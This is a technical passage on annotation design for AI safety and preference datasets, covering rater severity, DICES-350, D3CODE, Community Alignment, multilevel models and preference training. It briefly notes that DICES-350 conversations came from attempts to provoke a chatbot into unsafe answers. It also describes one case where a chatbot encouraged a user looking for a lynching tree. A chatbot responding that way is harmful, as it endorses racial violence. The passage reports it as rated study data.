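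Estimating whether an annotator's severity changes with the group means splitting their few ratings into even smaller sets. Wind and Ge (2021), in *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks*, warn that such biases are hard to detect when each performance has only one or two ratings. Wind (2023), in *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, adds that sparse designs can produce more false alarms, in which a statistical artifact makes an examiner appear to treat a group differently.

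Suppose, for example, that the same four annotators rate every comment about a group, and one of them is a full point more sensitive to these comments than to others. The estimated comment scores rise by about a quarter of a point. That annotator then appears only 0.75 points more sensitive, and the other three appear 0.25 points too lenient on these comments, although their standards haven't changed. With 100 annotators per comment, the distortion would be only 0.01 points. Wind's remedy is a sequential procedure that separates real differences between annotators from artificial ones. On real essay ratings, it changed which examiners appeared to treat groups differently.

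### Placing language models on the human scale

A link set also lets later researchers compare new annotators with the original ones. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 70 reference comments. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then calculated each model's severity. All nine models tended to rate comments as more hateful than the median human annotator did.

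The models' severity varied with the question and with the group a comment was about. They were more likely than their overall severity predicted to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to find dehumanization, violence or support for genocide. In a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models were more sensitive than predicted to comments about Muslims, and most were less sensitive to comments about gay people. Correcting only for overall severity would therefore not make their ratings interchangeable with human ones.

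### What carries over to pairwise choices

A constant severity cancels when someone chooses between two responses, just as generosity did in PRISM, so a collector of comparisons doesn't need links to correct for it. But differences in what people value remain. Suppose annotator j gives $\beta_j$ extra points to responses that affirm religious faith, and only A does so. The probability of choosing A over B is then

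$$\sigma(r_A-r_B+\beta_j).$$

If A and B are otherwise equally good and $\beta_j$ is 2, this person chooses A 88% of the time, while someone with no such preference chooses it half the time.

Two groups of annotators that share no comparisons create the same ambiguity as the two groups of comment raters. If one group chooses religious responses 88% of the time and the other 50%, the first group may value religion more, or the religious responses it saw may have been better written. Raising $r_A$ by two points in all of the first group's comparisons and lowering its members' $\beta_j$ by two points leaves every probability the same. Having both groups judge some of the same comparisons distinguishes the two explanations.

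One link comparison can reveal a difference between large groups but is weak evidence about an individual, who makes only one choice. With ten link comparisons, each between a religious and a nonreligious response, 89% of people with a two-point preference for religious responses would choose them at least eight times, compared with about 5% of people with no preference. As in any preference dataset, the comparisons can detect this preference only if the responses differ in religious content.

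Responses need to be connected as well as people, because sets of responses with no comparisons between them can't be ranked together. One judge's comparisons can fall into separate sets even when everyone's comparisons together are connected. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) requires only that the combined comparisons form a connected graph, and assumes enough common structure to align the judges' scores. For a judge with unusual values, part of the estimated preference therefore comes from other people's choices.

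Preference datasets almost always have such gaps, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Reward modeling bridges them by assuming that the same features matter for every prompt. *DIAL* (2026) proves that scores are identifiable even for items that nobody compared, provided that every score is exactly a weighted sum of known features and the comparisons vary enough to determine all the weights.

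## DICES-350: every annotator rates every conversation

A dense design needs no link set, because any two annotators have judged all the same items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a rare example, in which 123 people in the United States rated the safety of the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the notation of the annotation table, N and M are both 350, J and K are both 123, and all 43,050 cells are filled. The same number of ratings could have covered 43,050 conversations once each.

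The conversations come from a collection in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Annotators rated the chatbot's last response by answering 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made that person's overall rating "unsafe". After quality checks, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". These are ratings of single responses, but a dataset in which every annotator judged every comparison would have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

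### Twelve cells of unequal size

Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit ten people for each of 12 combinations of age group (Generation Z, millennials, and Generation X or older) and ethnic group (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Recruiting equal numbers gives small groups more members than a random sample would. If an ethnic group makes up 6% of the population, a random sample of 120 people would include about seven of its members, compared with 30 in this plan.

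The actual pool was less even. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 104 who remained, 13 were multiracial, a category outside the 12 cells. One cell had 18 members, while the cell for White millennials had two (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023, *GRASP*).

The quality checks removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that one reason to examine an annotator's ratings was that they disagreed with others unusually often, although the researchers inspected each case by hand before removing anyone. Such a check can exclude careful dissenters, so a dataset may lack some minority judgments even when every remaining annotator has rated every conversation.

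### Agreement within and between groups

GRASP is a method for testing whether members of a subgroup share a perspective. It first measures how much they agree with each other, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

If pairs of people disagree on 40% of conversations and chance alone would produce 48%, alpha is 0.17, which is about the usual level in DICES-350. Perfect agreement gives 1. GRASP makes a similar calculation for pairs with one person inside the group and one outside. Dividing alpha by this second result gives the group association index. An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, while an index below 1 suggests that the trait groups people with different views.

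| Group | People | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine annotators | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men had the highest index and chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed less with each other than with everyone else. Grouping annotators by ethnicity alone would give White annotators a combined index of 0.91 and hide this contrast. Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant result.

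To test significance, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and counted how often the shuffled groups gave a more extreme value than the real ones. Each person's 350 ratings stayed together, so the test doesn't treat them as independent evidence. Of 60 results (three measures for each of 20 groups), 17 passed the 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about six rather than three, because the test counts only extremes in the same direction as the result, which doubles the false positive rate.

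Only the index for White men and the agreement of Latine women with everyone else remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The data therefore support the general claim that ethnicity and gender matter in combination, but they are weak evidence about most individual groups.

A later analysis also found small effects. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, measured how far ratings of racial and other bias in a conversation form separate peaks, and whether dividing annotators by a trait explains them. Ethnicity was the strongest factor in DICES-350, but every ethnic group's score was within 0.07 of zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

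### D3CODE: more people, fewer ratings each

D3CODE spreads its ratings over far more people than DICES-350 does. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive 4,554 social media comments were. Each person rated 35 of these comments, less than 1% of the total, and five control items that tested their attention. Every comment has ratings from at least three people in each region, so at least 24 in all, and 33 on average.

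Prabhakaran and colleagues also applied GRASP to these data. Six of the eight regions had an index significantly above 1, and three of them (sub-Saharan Africa, North America and Western Europe) remained significant after the correction. Their indices, from 1.22 to 1.36, are similar to those of the more cohesive groups in DICES-350, but each region has more than 500 annotators, so chance is a less likely explanation.

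D3CODE is much weaker evidence about any single comment. Davani and colleagues list comments that split the regions. One, a complaint about transgender athletes, was found offensive by the majority in four regions and inoffensive by the majority in the other four. But if 60% of a region's population finds a comment offensive, the majority of three people chosen at random from that region will find it inoffensive 35% of the time. The listed comments were also the most divisive of more than 4,500, so chance has probably exaggerated the splits.

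*DIVE*, a dataset of generated images, has an intermediate design. According to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), it contains 31,980 ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs by people from 30 demographic cells. Each pair has ratings from 20 to 30 of the cells, usually about one per cell. An analyst can compare the cells' average ratings across many images, but can't tell from one person's rating how the rest of the cell would rate a particular image.

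### The same conversation, seen by everyone

In one DICES-350 conversation, a user talks about looking for a lynching tree, and the chatbot responds encouragingly. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White annotators and 70% of the 23 Black annotators rated the conversation unsafe. Everyone read the same exchange, so the gap can't be due to one group seeing a worse response.

The 34-percentage-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if the researchers had chosen this conversation in advance. But among 350 conversations, about 17 would show a gap significant at the 5% level even if the two groups never differed. Analysts who search the table for such gaps should confirm them with new annotators.

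Of the 104 people who rated this conversation, 61 rated it unsafe. An analyst can sample smaller panels from these ratings to see what a more typical dataset, with fewer raters per conversation, would have recorded. About a third of randomly chosen panels of five would have had no majority for "unsafe".

Averaging over conversations can hide differences between groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos illustrate this with two simulated comments. If women find only the first toxic and men only the second, each gender rates half of the comments toxic, so their averages are identical even though they disagree about both comments.

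Because every annotator rated all 350 conversations, researchers can also compare individuals with their own subgroup. The estimated share of conversations an annotator would call unsafe has a standard error of at most 2.7 percentage points, and any two of the 104 annotators can be compared on the full set. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, by contrast, nobody rated more than 26 comments.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used these long records to infer each annotator's rules for calling a response unsafe. A rule combines features of the conversation, such as the user making a false claim and the chatbot changing the subject. The researchers compared each person's rules with rules fitted to labels from safety experts.

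Some annotators misunderstood the task and rated the user's harmful message instead of the chatbot's response. Others thought it unsafe for the chatbot to dodge a harmful statement without rejecting it, a case the instructions didn't clearly settle. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but the developer has to decide whether dodging is acceptable. A filter based on agreement with the experts would have treated both groups' ratings as mistakes.

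The inferred rules are approximate. In tests on labels written by language models, they reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels. With only 350 ratings per person and many possible features, some rules probably fit by chance.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. They suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. This would protect people who see a danger that others miss, but not people who find the majority too strict, because a rule can only mark a response as unsafe.

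### Groups defined by judgments

Because all annotators rated the same conversations, an analyst can group annotators by how they judge instead of by recorded traits. The analyst can measure how similar any two annotators are by counting how often they gave the same rating, without a model to fill in missing answers. The low index for Asian women in GRASP suggests that groups formed this way would include people from different demographic groups.

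Davani and colleagues tried a related approach in D3CODE, sorting people into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One cluster had an index of 1.46, higher than any region's, but another had 0.75, and the regions were more distinct overall. People with similar values therefore tended to make similar judgments only in some clusters.

Clustering will produce groups even from random ratings, so analysts need to check the groups it finds. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that for every DICES conversation, some set of annotators showed no internal division, but with so many annotators, such a set will almost always exist. Because every annotator rated every conversation, analysts can run a stricter test by forming groups from half of the conversations and checking whether they still differ in the same way on the other half.

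### Ten people are still only ten people

The cells of DICES-350 are too small to show what a subgroup thinks of a single conversation. If a subgroup's population is evenly divided, the share of unsafe ratings among ten randomly chosen members has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10}} = 0.16.$$

If six of the ten rate a conversation unsafe, the share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

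Averaging over all 350 conversations helps less than one might expect. Ten people supply 3,500 ratings, and treating these as independent would give a standard error of 0.0085. But if the ten happen to include two unusually strict people, those two are strict throughout the table. Suppose that annotators' personal shares of unsafe ratings differ with a standard deviation of 0.15. With n people who each rate M conversations, the standard error is then about

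$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{n} + \frac{0.5^2}{n \times M}}.$$

For ten people, the first term alone is 0.047, more than five times the naive figure. Having them rate ten times as many conversations would shrink the second term but not the first. The true spread may be larger, since the estimates by Homan and colleagues correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 0.2.

The only way to reduce the first term is to recruit more people. The table shows three ways to spend 3,500 ratings on one subgroup:

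| People | Conversations per person | Ratings per conversation | Standard error of the subgroup's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 3,500 | 1 | 10 | 0.009 |

All three plans give each conversation ten ratings from the subgroup, so they are equally precise about a single conversation. But a collector who recruits more people learns less about each one. With 100 people and random assignment, two annotators would share only 3.5 conversations on average. With 3,500 people, each would rate only one conversation, so no one's ratings could be linked across conversations. The middle plan resembles D3CODE. Homan and colleagues likewise recommend that collectors on a tight budget give each person fewer items and recruit more people per item.

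These errors apply to conclusions about a wider population. An average that is only meant to describe the ten people in the table doesn't need to account for who else might have taken part.

### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates the variation between people, between conversations and between subgroups at the same time. In a simple version, the tendency to rate a conversation unsafe is

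$$\text{overall level} + \text{subgroup effect} + \text{person effect} + \text{conversation effect} + \text{noise}.$$

The person effect accounts for the fact that one annotator's ratings tend to be correlated. Without it, the model would count 3,500 ratings by ten people as 3,500 independent opinions.

Such a model can also shrink the estimates for small cells toward the values predicted from their members' age and ethnicity. Suppose the true cell averages vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and people within a cell vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. Under the shrinkage formula used for PRISM, the observed average of a ten-person cell gets a weight of about 0.53, and that of a two-person cell gets 0.18. If the two White millennials rated 20 percentage points more conversations unsafe than predicted, their cell's estimate would rise by less than four points.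 This limits the error if those two people happen to be unusual, but if White millennials in general really do differ from the prediction, the estimate will leave out most of the difference.

Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to the combined data from DICES-350 and its companion DICES-990, which covered 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations. Annotators varied almost as much as conversations did, with a standard deviation of 0.85 for annotators and 0.89 for conversations on the model's scale. Adding ethnicity, gender, age and education to the model barely changed the variation between annotators.

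Annotators' recorded traits also explained little in other datasets. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) analysed eight safety datasets, including D3CODE and DICES-990. On average, accounting for demographic traits reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by 5.25%, and accounting for their country's cultural zone reduced it by 5.08%.

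Even so, Saakyan and colleagues estimate that annotation without regard to culture would label about 10% of items safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe. This is compatible with the 5% figures, which concern how strict people are across all items, because a group that is stricter on some items and more lenient on others can be about as strict as other groups on average.

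### Weighting to the population

Having equal numbers of annotators in each subgroup is useful for studying subgroups, but the pooled result doesn't represent the population. Weighting each subgroup's average by the subgroup's share of the population corrects this. Analysts often use a multilevel model to estimate each subgroup's average, then weight the estimates by census counts.

The conversation about lynching shows how much weighting can matter. Of the 48 Black and White annotators, 52% rated it unsafe. In a population with five White people for every Black person, the weighted share would be

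$$\frac{5 \times 36\% + 1 \times 70\%}{6} = 42\%.$$

Weighting changes the majority verdict because it removes the extra influence that the design gave to Black annotators. This is appropriate for estimating public opinion, but not for a developer who wants to know whether some group finds the response threatening, since a weighted total can hide the difference that the equal cells revealed. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. Most of the weight falls on 25 people, so the 48 annotators provide about as much information as 34 equally weighted ones.

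Neither method can add people who didn't take part. If those who accept paid annotation work are five percentage points more tolerant than others of the same age and ethnicity, every cell is off by five points, and so is the weighted total. The same applies to unrecorded differences in religion or politics. When data are scarce, even a good model gives uncertain estimates. The two datasets included only ten Indigenous annotators. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous annotators without a college education were about three times as likely as comparable White annotators to rate content unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.8 to 16 times.

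The ratings are also limited because all 350 conversations came from attempts to provoke the chatbot. A subgroup's average describes how its members reacted to these conversations, not how they would react to everyday use, and more annotators or better weights wouldn't change that.

### Training when every type judges every comparison

Having every annotator judge every comparison could also help train a language model. Shirali and colleagues consider an idealized case where a population has a few equally common types of people, and one person of each type judges every comparison. As before, the goal is a model that favors the response with the highest average reward.

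Their Proposition 6.1 shows that direct training, without a separate reward model, can reach this goal by using only unanimous comparisons. Let $d_u$ be the lead of response 1 over response 2 for type u. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that all types choose response 1, divided by the probability that all choose response 2, is

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(d_u)}{\sigma(-d_u)} = \prod_u e^{d_u} = e^{\sum_u d_u}.$$

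The sum is the average lead times the number of types. The method therefore applies the DPO loss to unanimous comparisons, with the model's lead multiplied by the number of types, and gives all other comparisons a loss of zero.

This works in the earlier example of three types who compare summaries, where medium narrowly beats short in individual votes although short has the higher average reward. All three types choose medium in 2.5% of comparisons and short in 6.9%. Short therefore wins 73% of the unanimous comparisons, in line with its higher average reward. But the method discards the 91% of comparisons that aren't unanimous.

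Discarding comparisons on which types disagree removes more data as the number of types grows. If each type has a 74% probability of preferring the same response, three types agree on 42% of comparisons and ten types agree on only 5%. If each of the 104 annotators in DICES-350 counted as a separate type, almost no comparisons would be unanimous.

Theorem 6.2 shows that no direct loss guaranteed to find the best model can avoid this once there are more than three types. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give them. Roughly, such a loss uses a single lead for each pair, while the frequency of each kind of split also depends on how leads vary between types. The minority judgments that the collector paid to record would then have no direct effect on training.

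In the earlier experiment with three simulated types, unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward by 4.3 percentage points, both for reward models and for direct training. But every comparison in that experiment yielded a usable label, because the simulated types chose again until they agreed. A collector can't keep asking real people the same question until they agree, so the gain would have to outweigh the loss of every comparison that divides them.

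Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste. In the summary example, type A's votes would put medium ahead by one point, type B's would put short ahead by three, and type C's would put medium ahead by one. On average, short leads by a third of a point, and every judgment contributes to that result. The averaged scores can then supply new labels for DPO, as with the personal models for PRISM, but this requires training and storing a model for each type.

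The averages depend on how well the types group people who judge alike. Age and ethnicity would be poor substitutes for such types in DICES-350, where people who share these traits often judge differently. Grouping people by their judgments could work better, but the developer would need enough people of each type to estimate its rewards. Strong preferences are especially hard to measure. Type B chooses medium over short only 5% of the time, and if the observed share were 2.5% by chance, the estimated difference between its rewards for short and medium would rise from 3 points to 3.7.

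## Community Alignment: a shared core of prompts and a wider set of responses

Community Alignment, which Meta released in July 2025, combines a shared core of prompts that many people judged with prompts that annotators wrote themselves. DICES-350 records many people's reactions to the same conversations, but not what they would have asked a chatbot themselves. PRISM shows what people ask, although no two participants judged the same responses.

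The first version of Community Alignment had almost 200,000 comparisons. After a second round of collection that autumn, Zhang and colleagues reported 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At each turn of a conversation, annotators chose the best of four responses based on their own opinion. The researchers supplied the first prompt in some conversations, and annotators wrote all the other prompts. The data include annotator identifiers, and the median annotator held 26 conversations and made 67 choices.

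Each choice counts as a comparison in the dataset, so the 233,319 comparisons are N × K in the notation of the annotation table. J is 3,603 and M is about 65. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its responses, which accounts for at least 25,820 choices, or 11% of the total. Only first turns can overlap, and conversations average about 2.6 turns, so the shared core can't be more than about 39% of choices. The researchers had 1,146 English prompts translated into the other languages, so the 2,582 sets apparently include each language version separately.

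### What each part can answer

| Question | Shared core | Annotators' own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| How divided are people over one prompt? | A rough answer from ten or more choices | No answer from a single choice |
| Do two groups react differently to the same responses? | Yes, averaged over many prompts | Only with a model that compares different texts |
| What does one person tend to prefer? | Few choices, but comparable with other people's | More choices, on subjects that person cares about |
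| What do people want to ask? | No information | Yes |

A panel of ten is still small, especially for studying subgroups. About 12% of the US annotators are Black, so a random panel of ten US annotators would include about one Black annotator on average and none 28% of the time. The core is more useful for averages over many prompts. Each panel of ten contains 45 pairs of people, so the core has at least 116,000 pairs who chose from the same responses. An analyst could use them to test whether pairs of the same age or gender agree more often than other pairs.

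Comparing countries takes more care. Translators translated the prompts, but Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B generated the responses. If it generated them separately in each language, French and Brazilian annotators chose from different responses, and a difference in their choices could come from the responses rather than their preferences.

The core also links annotators less directly than the link set in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where many people rated the same few items. If the 2,582 sets are spread evenly over five languages, each language has about 516. Even if all 26 of a typical annotator's conversations began with a randomly assigned shared prompt, two such annotators in the same language would share only 1.3 comparisons on average. An analyst would have to compare most pairs of people through chains of other annotators.

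For individuals, the main advantage is the number of choices. In the shrinkage example used for PRISM, a person's own record gets a weight of 0.76 after 19 judgments, the median in PRISM, and 0.92 after 67.

Personal reward models for PRISM may have learned what people ask about instead of what they like. With Community Alignment, an analyst could fit such models to annotators' own prompts and test them on the shared ones. Annotators choose from the same four responses to each shared prompt, so the topic can't explain differences in their choices. Success on this test would therefore be good evidence that the models had learned personal preferences.

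The shared core of prompts leaves out the subjects on which minorities may differ most. The researchers used Llama to write these prompts and instructed it to avoid politics, health, hate speech and civil rights, among other topics. They encouraged annotators to raise religion, politics and family in their own conversations, but each comparison in those conversations usually has only one judgment.

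### Was it the first dataset with overlap?

Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompt. They mention DICES as an exception but do not count it because it concerns safety ratings.

The claim is wrong as stated, because two older datasets of general preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also have judgments from at least three people on each comparison. Community Alignment differs from them in its larger panels, combined with five countries and dozens of choices per person. The paper's conclusion makes a narrower claim, that no earlier preference dataset had both overlap and written explanations. Annotators explained 44% of their choices.

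### Preferences that no response expresses

More annotators can't reveal a preference if none of the responses expresses it. Let $x$ measure how traditional a response is, and let $\beta_j$ be the value that person j places on this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B is

$$\sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \beta_j (x_A - x_B)\big).$$

If both responses are equally traditional, the last term is zero and $\beta_j$ has no effect on the choice. The data would look the same whether a person cared deeply about tradition or not at all, so the preference isn't identifiable from such pairs.

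To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared people with 21 language models on two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

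The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice or a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses represented opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama's default answer. The researchers scored each choice 0 for traditional, 0.5 for balanced or 1 for secular-rational, used a similar scale for the other dimension, and averaged each person's scores. They also had the 21 models answer the same prompts freely, and a judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response.

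In English, all the models scored toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure excludes every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, so it doesn't mean that models fail to satisfy 59% of people. The researchers left these choices out because the default usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression response, and including it would have given that end of the scale two of the four options. The finding concerns models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

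The contents of a typical candidate set matter more for annotation design. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from one model, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, included a traditional response, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. At the 15% rate, only about ten of a person's 67 choices could show a preference for traditional responses. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, since it can change the wording without changing the values expressed.

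### Asking for four different responses

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely to appear. To do this, they ask one model to write all four responses together and tell it to represent diverse values.

GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, and each time it began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for diverse values, it suggested spending five minutes on the task in one answer and defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation in another.

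This method raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%. Independent sampling would need at least 23 responses per prompt to reach 60% for traditional values.

Negative correlation can explain only a small part of this increase. Suppose a model writes a traditional response to a prompt with probability $p$. Four independent responses include at least one traditional response with probability $1-(1-p)^4$. If the four were arranged to avoid duplicates as far as possible, this probability would be $4p$, or 1 if $p$ is above one quarter. That is at most 1.46 times the probability for independent responses, so avoiding duplicates could raise coverage from 15% to 22% at most. The rest of the increase must come from the instruction making traditional responses more common.

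The method therefore also changes how often annotators compare different kinds of response. As the Pew example showed, this can change which response a pooled reward model ranks first. An analyst can learn more preferences from a wider set of candidates, but must still decide how to combine them.

### Testing the candidates in training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the candidate responses affect what a model can learn. They used three sets of responses to PRISM's opening prompts: independent responses from Llama, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from Llama. In each set, a GPT-4o judge chose the response to each prompt that best fitted a given value.

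They then tried to steer two Llama models toward that value with four methods: showing the model ten examples in its instructions, fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows results for the larger model after DPO. A win means the judge found the trained model's answer closer to the target value than the original model's, so a 50% win rate indicates no change.

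| Target value | Independent, one model | Independent, 21 models | Negatively correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The three methods that retrain the model raised win rates from near chance in most cases to around 70–90%. Win rates for secular-rational values reached only 55–70%, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Using examples alone worked less well, and the smaller model's win rate for survival values was 43%.

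The same judge labeled the training data and evaluated the results, which would be a serious flaw in a study of human preferences. Zhang and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a model can learn the judge's preferences from different sets of candidate responses. Because they used the same judge for all three sets, its errors can't easily explain why training failed with independent responses and succeeded with the other two.

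This defence works for the comparison between datasets, but it doesn't show that people would find the trained models' answers more traditional, or that training would work as well with human labels. Each training run also had a single judge with one consistent goal, whereas real annotators disagree. The researchers consider their positive result weaker than their negative one, because they tested the new method on only two value dimensions.

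### How the wider choice changed the data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined how responses differ within preference datasets. They trained a network to summarise the difference between two responses using about four of 32 features, then had a language model describe each feature in words. Although PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to talk about their values, PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

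Asking for diverse values can also produce irrelevant answers. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators were indifferent to the environment, since most placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that sustainability had little to do with the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it even in answers to questions about the environment.

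Responses that differ in values do not necessarily differ in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether annotators favor responses that agree with the user. In Community Alignment, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 15.8% of pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 10.6 points in HH-RLHF. The researchers, at Meta, suggest that the result depends on who is asked and how.

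The candidate responses also explain part of the difference. In Community Alignment, the two responses were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF, so annotators had fewer chances to show a preference for agreeable responses. But when the responses did differ, annotators chose the more agreeable one 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in HH-RLHF, so the annotators, their instructions or the kinds of claims in the prompts must also matter.

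### Looking for individual preferences

Movva and colleagues also used the annotator identifiers to find features on which people differ. Annotators disagreed most about whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and a single pooled score would override their preference.

The researchers then estimated this one preference for each frequent annotator, using up to 16 conversations and shrinking the estimate toward the average. This improved predictions for that person's other conversations by up to 1.1% on a measure of how well a model ranks preferred responses above rejected ones. The gain is small, but a developer could offer a choice of format with little risk of reinforcing someone's political views.

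A broader attempt found no benefit from modelling individual differences. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divided each person's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. They fitted this model to 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each (a choice from four responses gives three pairs). The shared part correctly predicted 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from. Adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even for people with more than 200 pairs. The deviations didn't help on PRISM either.

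To check that the method could find individual preferences, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial one to PRISM's data, giving two groups opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real datasets therefore probably don't contain differences as strong and simple as the artificial one, at least in a form this reward model represents. They acknowledge that weaker preferences, or ones the model encodes differently, could still exist. That would be consistent with the result on lists and paragraphs, since estimating one carefully chosen preference takes less data than estimating a person's whole reward function.

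Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the released code for LoRe, the low-rank method described in the discussion of PRISM. LoRe had appeared to predict new people's choices ten percentage points better than a single model, but its code formatted rejected responses differently from preferred ones, with stray brackets and quotation marks that revealed which was which. They report, citing correspondence with LoRe's creators, that this error affected the published accuracies. The ten-point gain is therefore not reliable evidence that personal reward models work on PRISM.

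Neither study tested its personal models specifically on the shared core. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) used the overlap to estimate how strongly people prefer one response to another, based on other annotators' judgments of the same responses. Strong preferences made comparisons in the training data easy for reward models to predict, but helped much less with new comparisons.

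### Who took part

Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education, but they didn't fully succeed. In India, 69% of annotators were men. In the United States, 77% had completed a post-secondary degree or gone on to graduate study, and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school. People over 55 had trouble with the software and often needed help by video call. All annotators had to know some English to read the instructions and explain their choices, which excluded many people in the four countries outside the United States.

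The second round of recruitment aimed to correct such gaps, but it made one result harder to interpret. In the balanced English-language data, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on new annotators with at most secondary education than on other new annotators. Almost all of the less educated group came from the second round, so an analyst can't easily tell whether the difference was due to their preferences or to something else that changed between rounds. Recruiting all groups at the same time would avoid this problem.

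The researchers also provide balanced subsets with 2,215 people in total. These come within five percentage points of the target shares for age, gender and ethnicity, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, where the gap is up to ten points. The subsets aren't balanced by education or politics. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating even the balanced subsets as fully representative, although the paper's abstract calls Community Alignment the most representative dataset of its kind.

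The responses also cover only some values. The two dimensions used in the tests didn't explain differences between countries on everyday prompts. For the dataset itself, the instruction to represent diverse values doesn't name any, so the values annotators could choose between depended on what Llama wrote. Even with this instruction, 40% of the sets in the coverage test had no traditional response.

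## Experiments on a fixed budget: more comparisons or more people per comparison

Meta split Community Alignment's judgments between a shared core of comparisons and others that only one person judged. Studies of how to divide a fixed budget reach conflicting conclusions, mainly because they estimate different things. Some favor collecting one judgment on each of as many items as possible, and others favor collecting up to 100 judgments on each of a few items.

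### One rating on more documents

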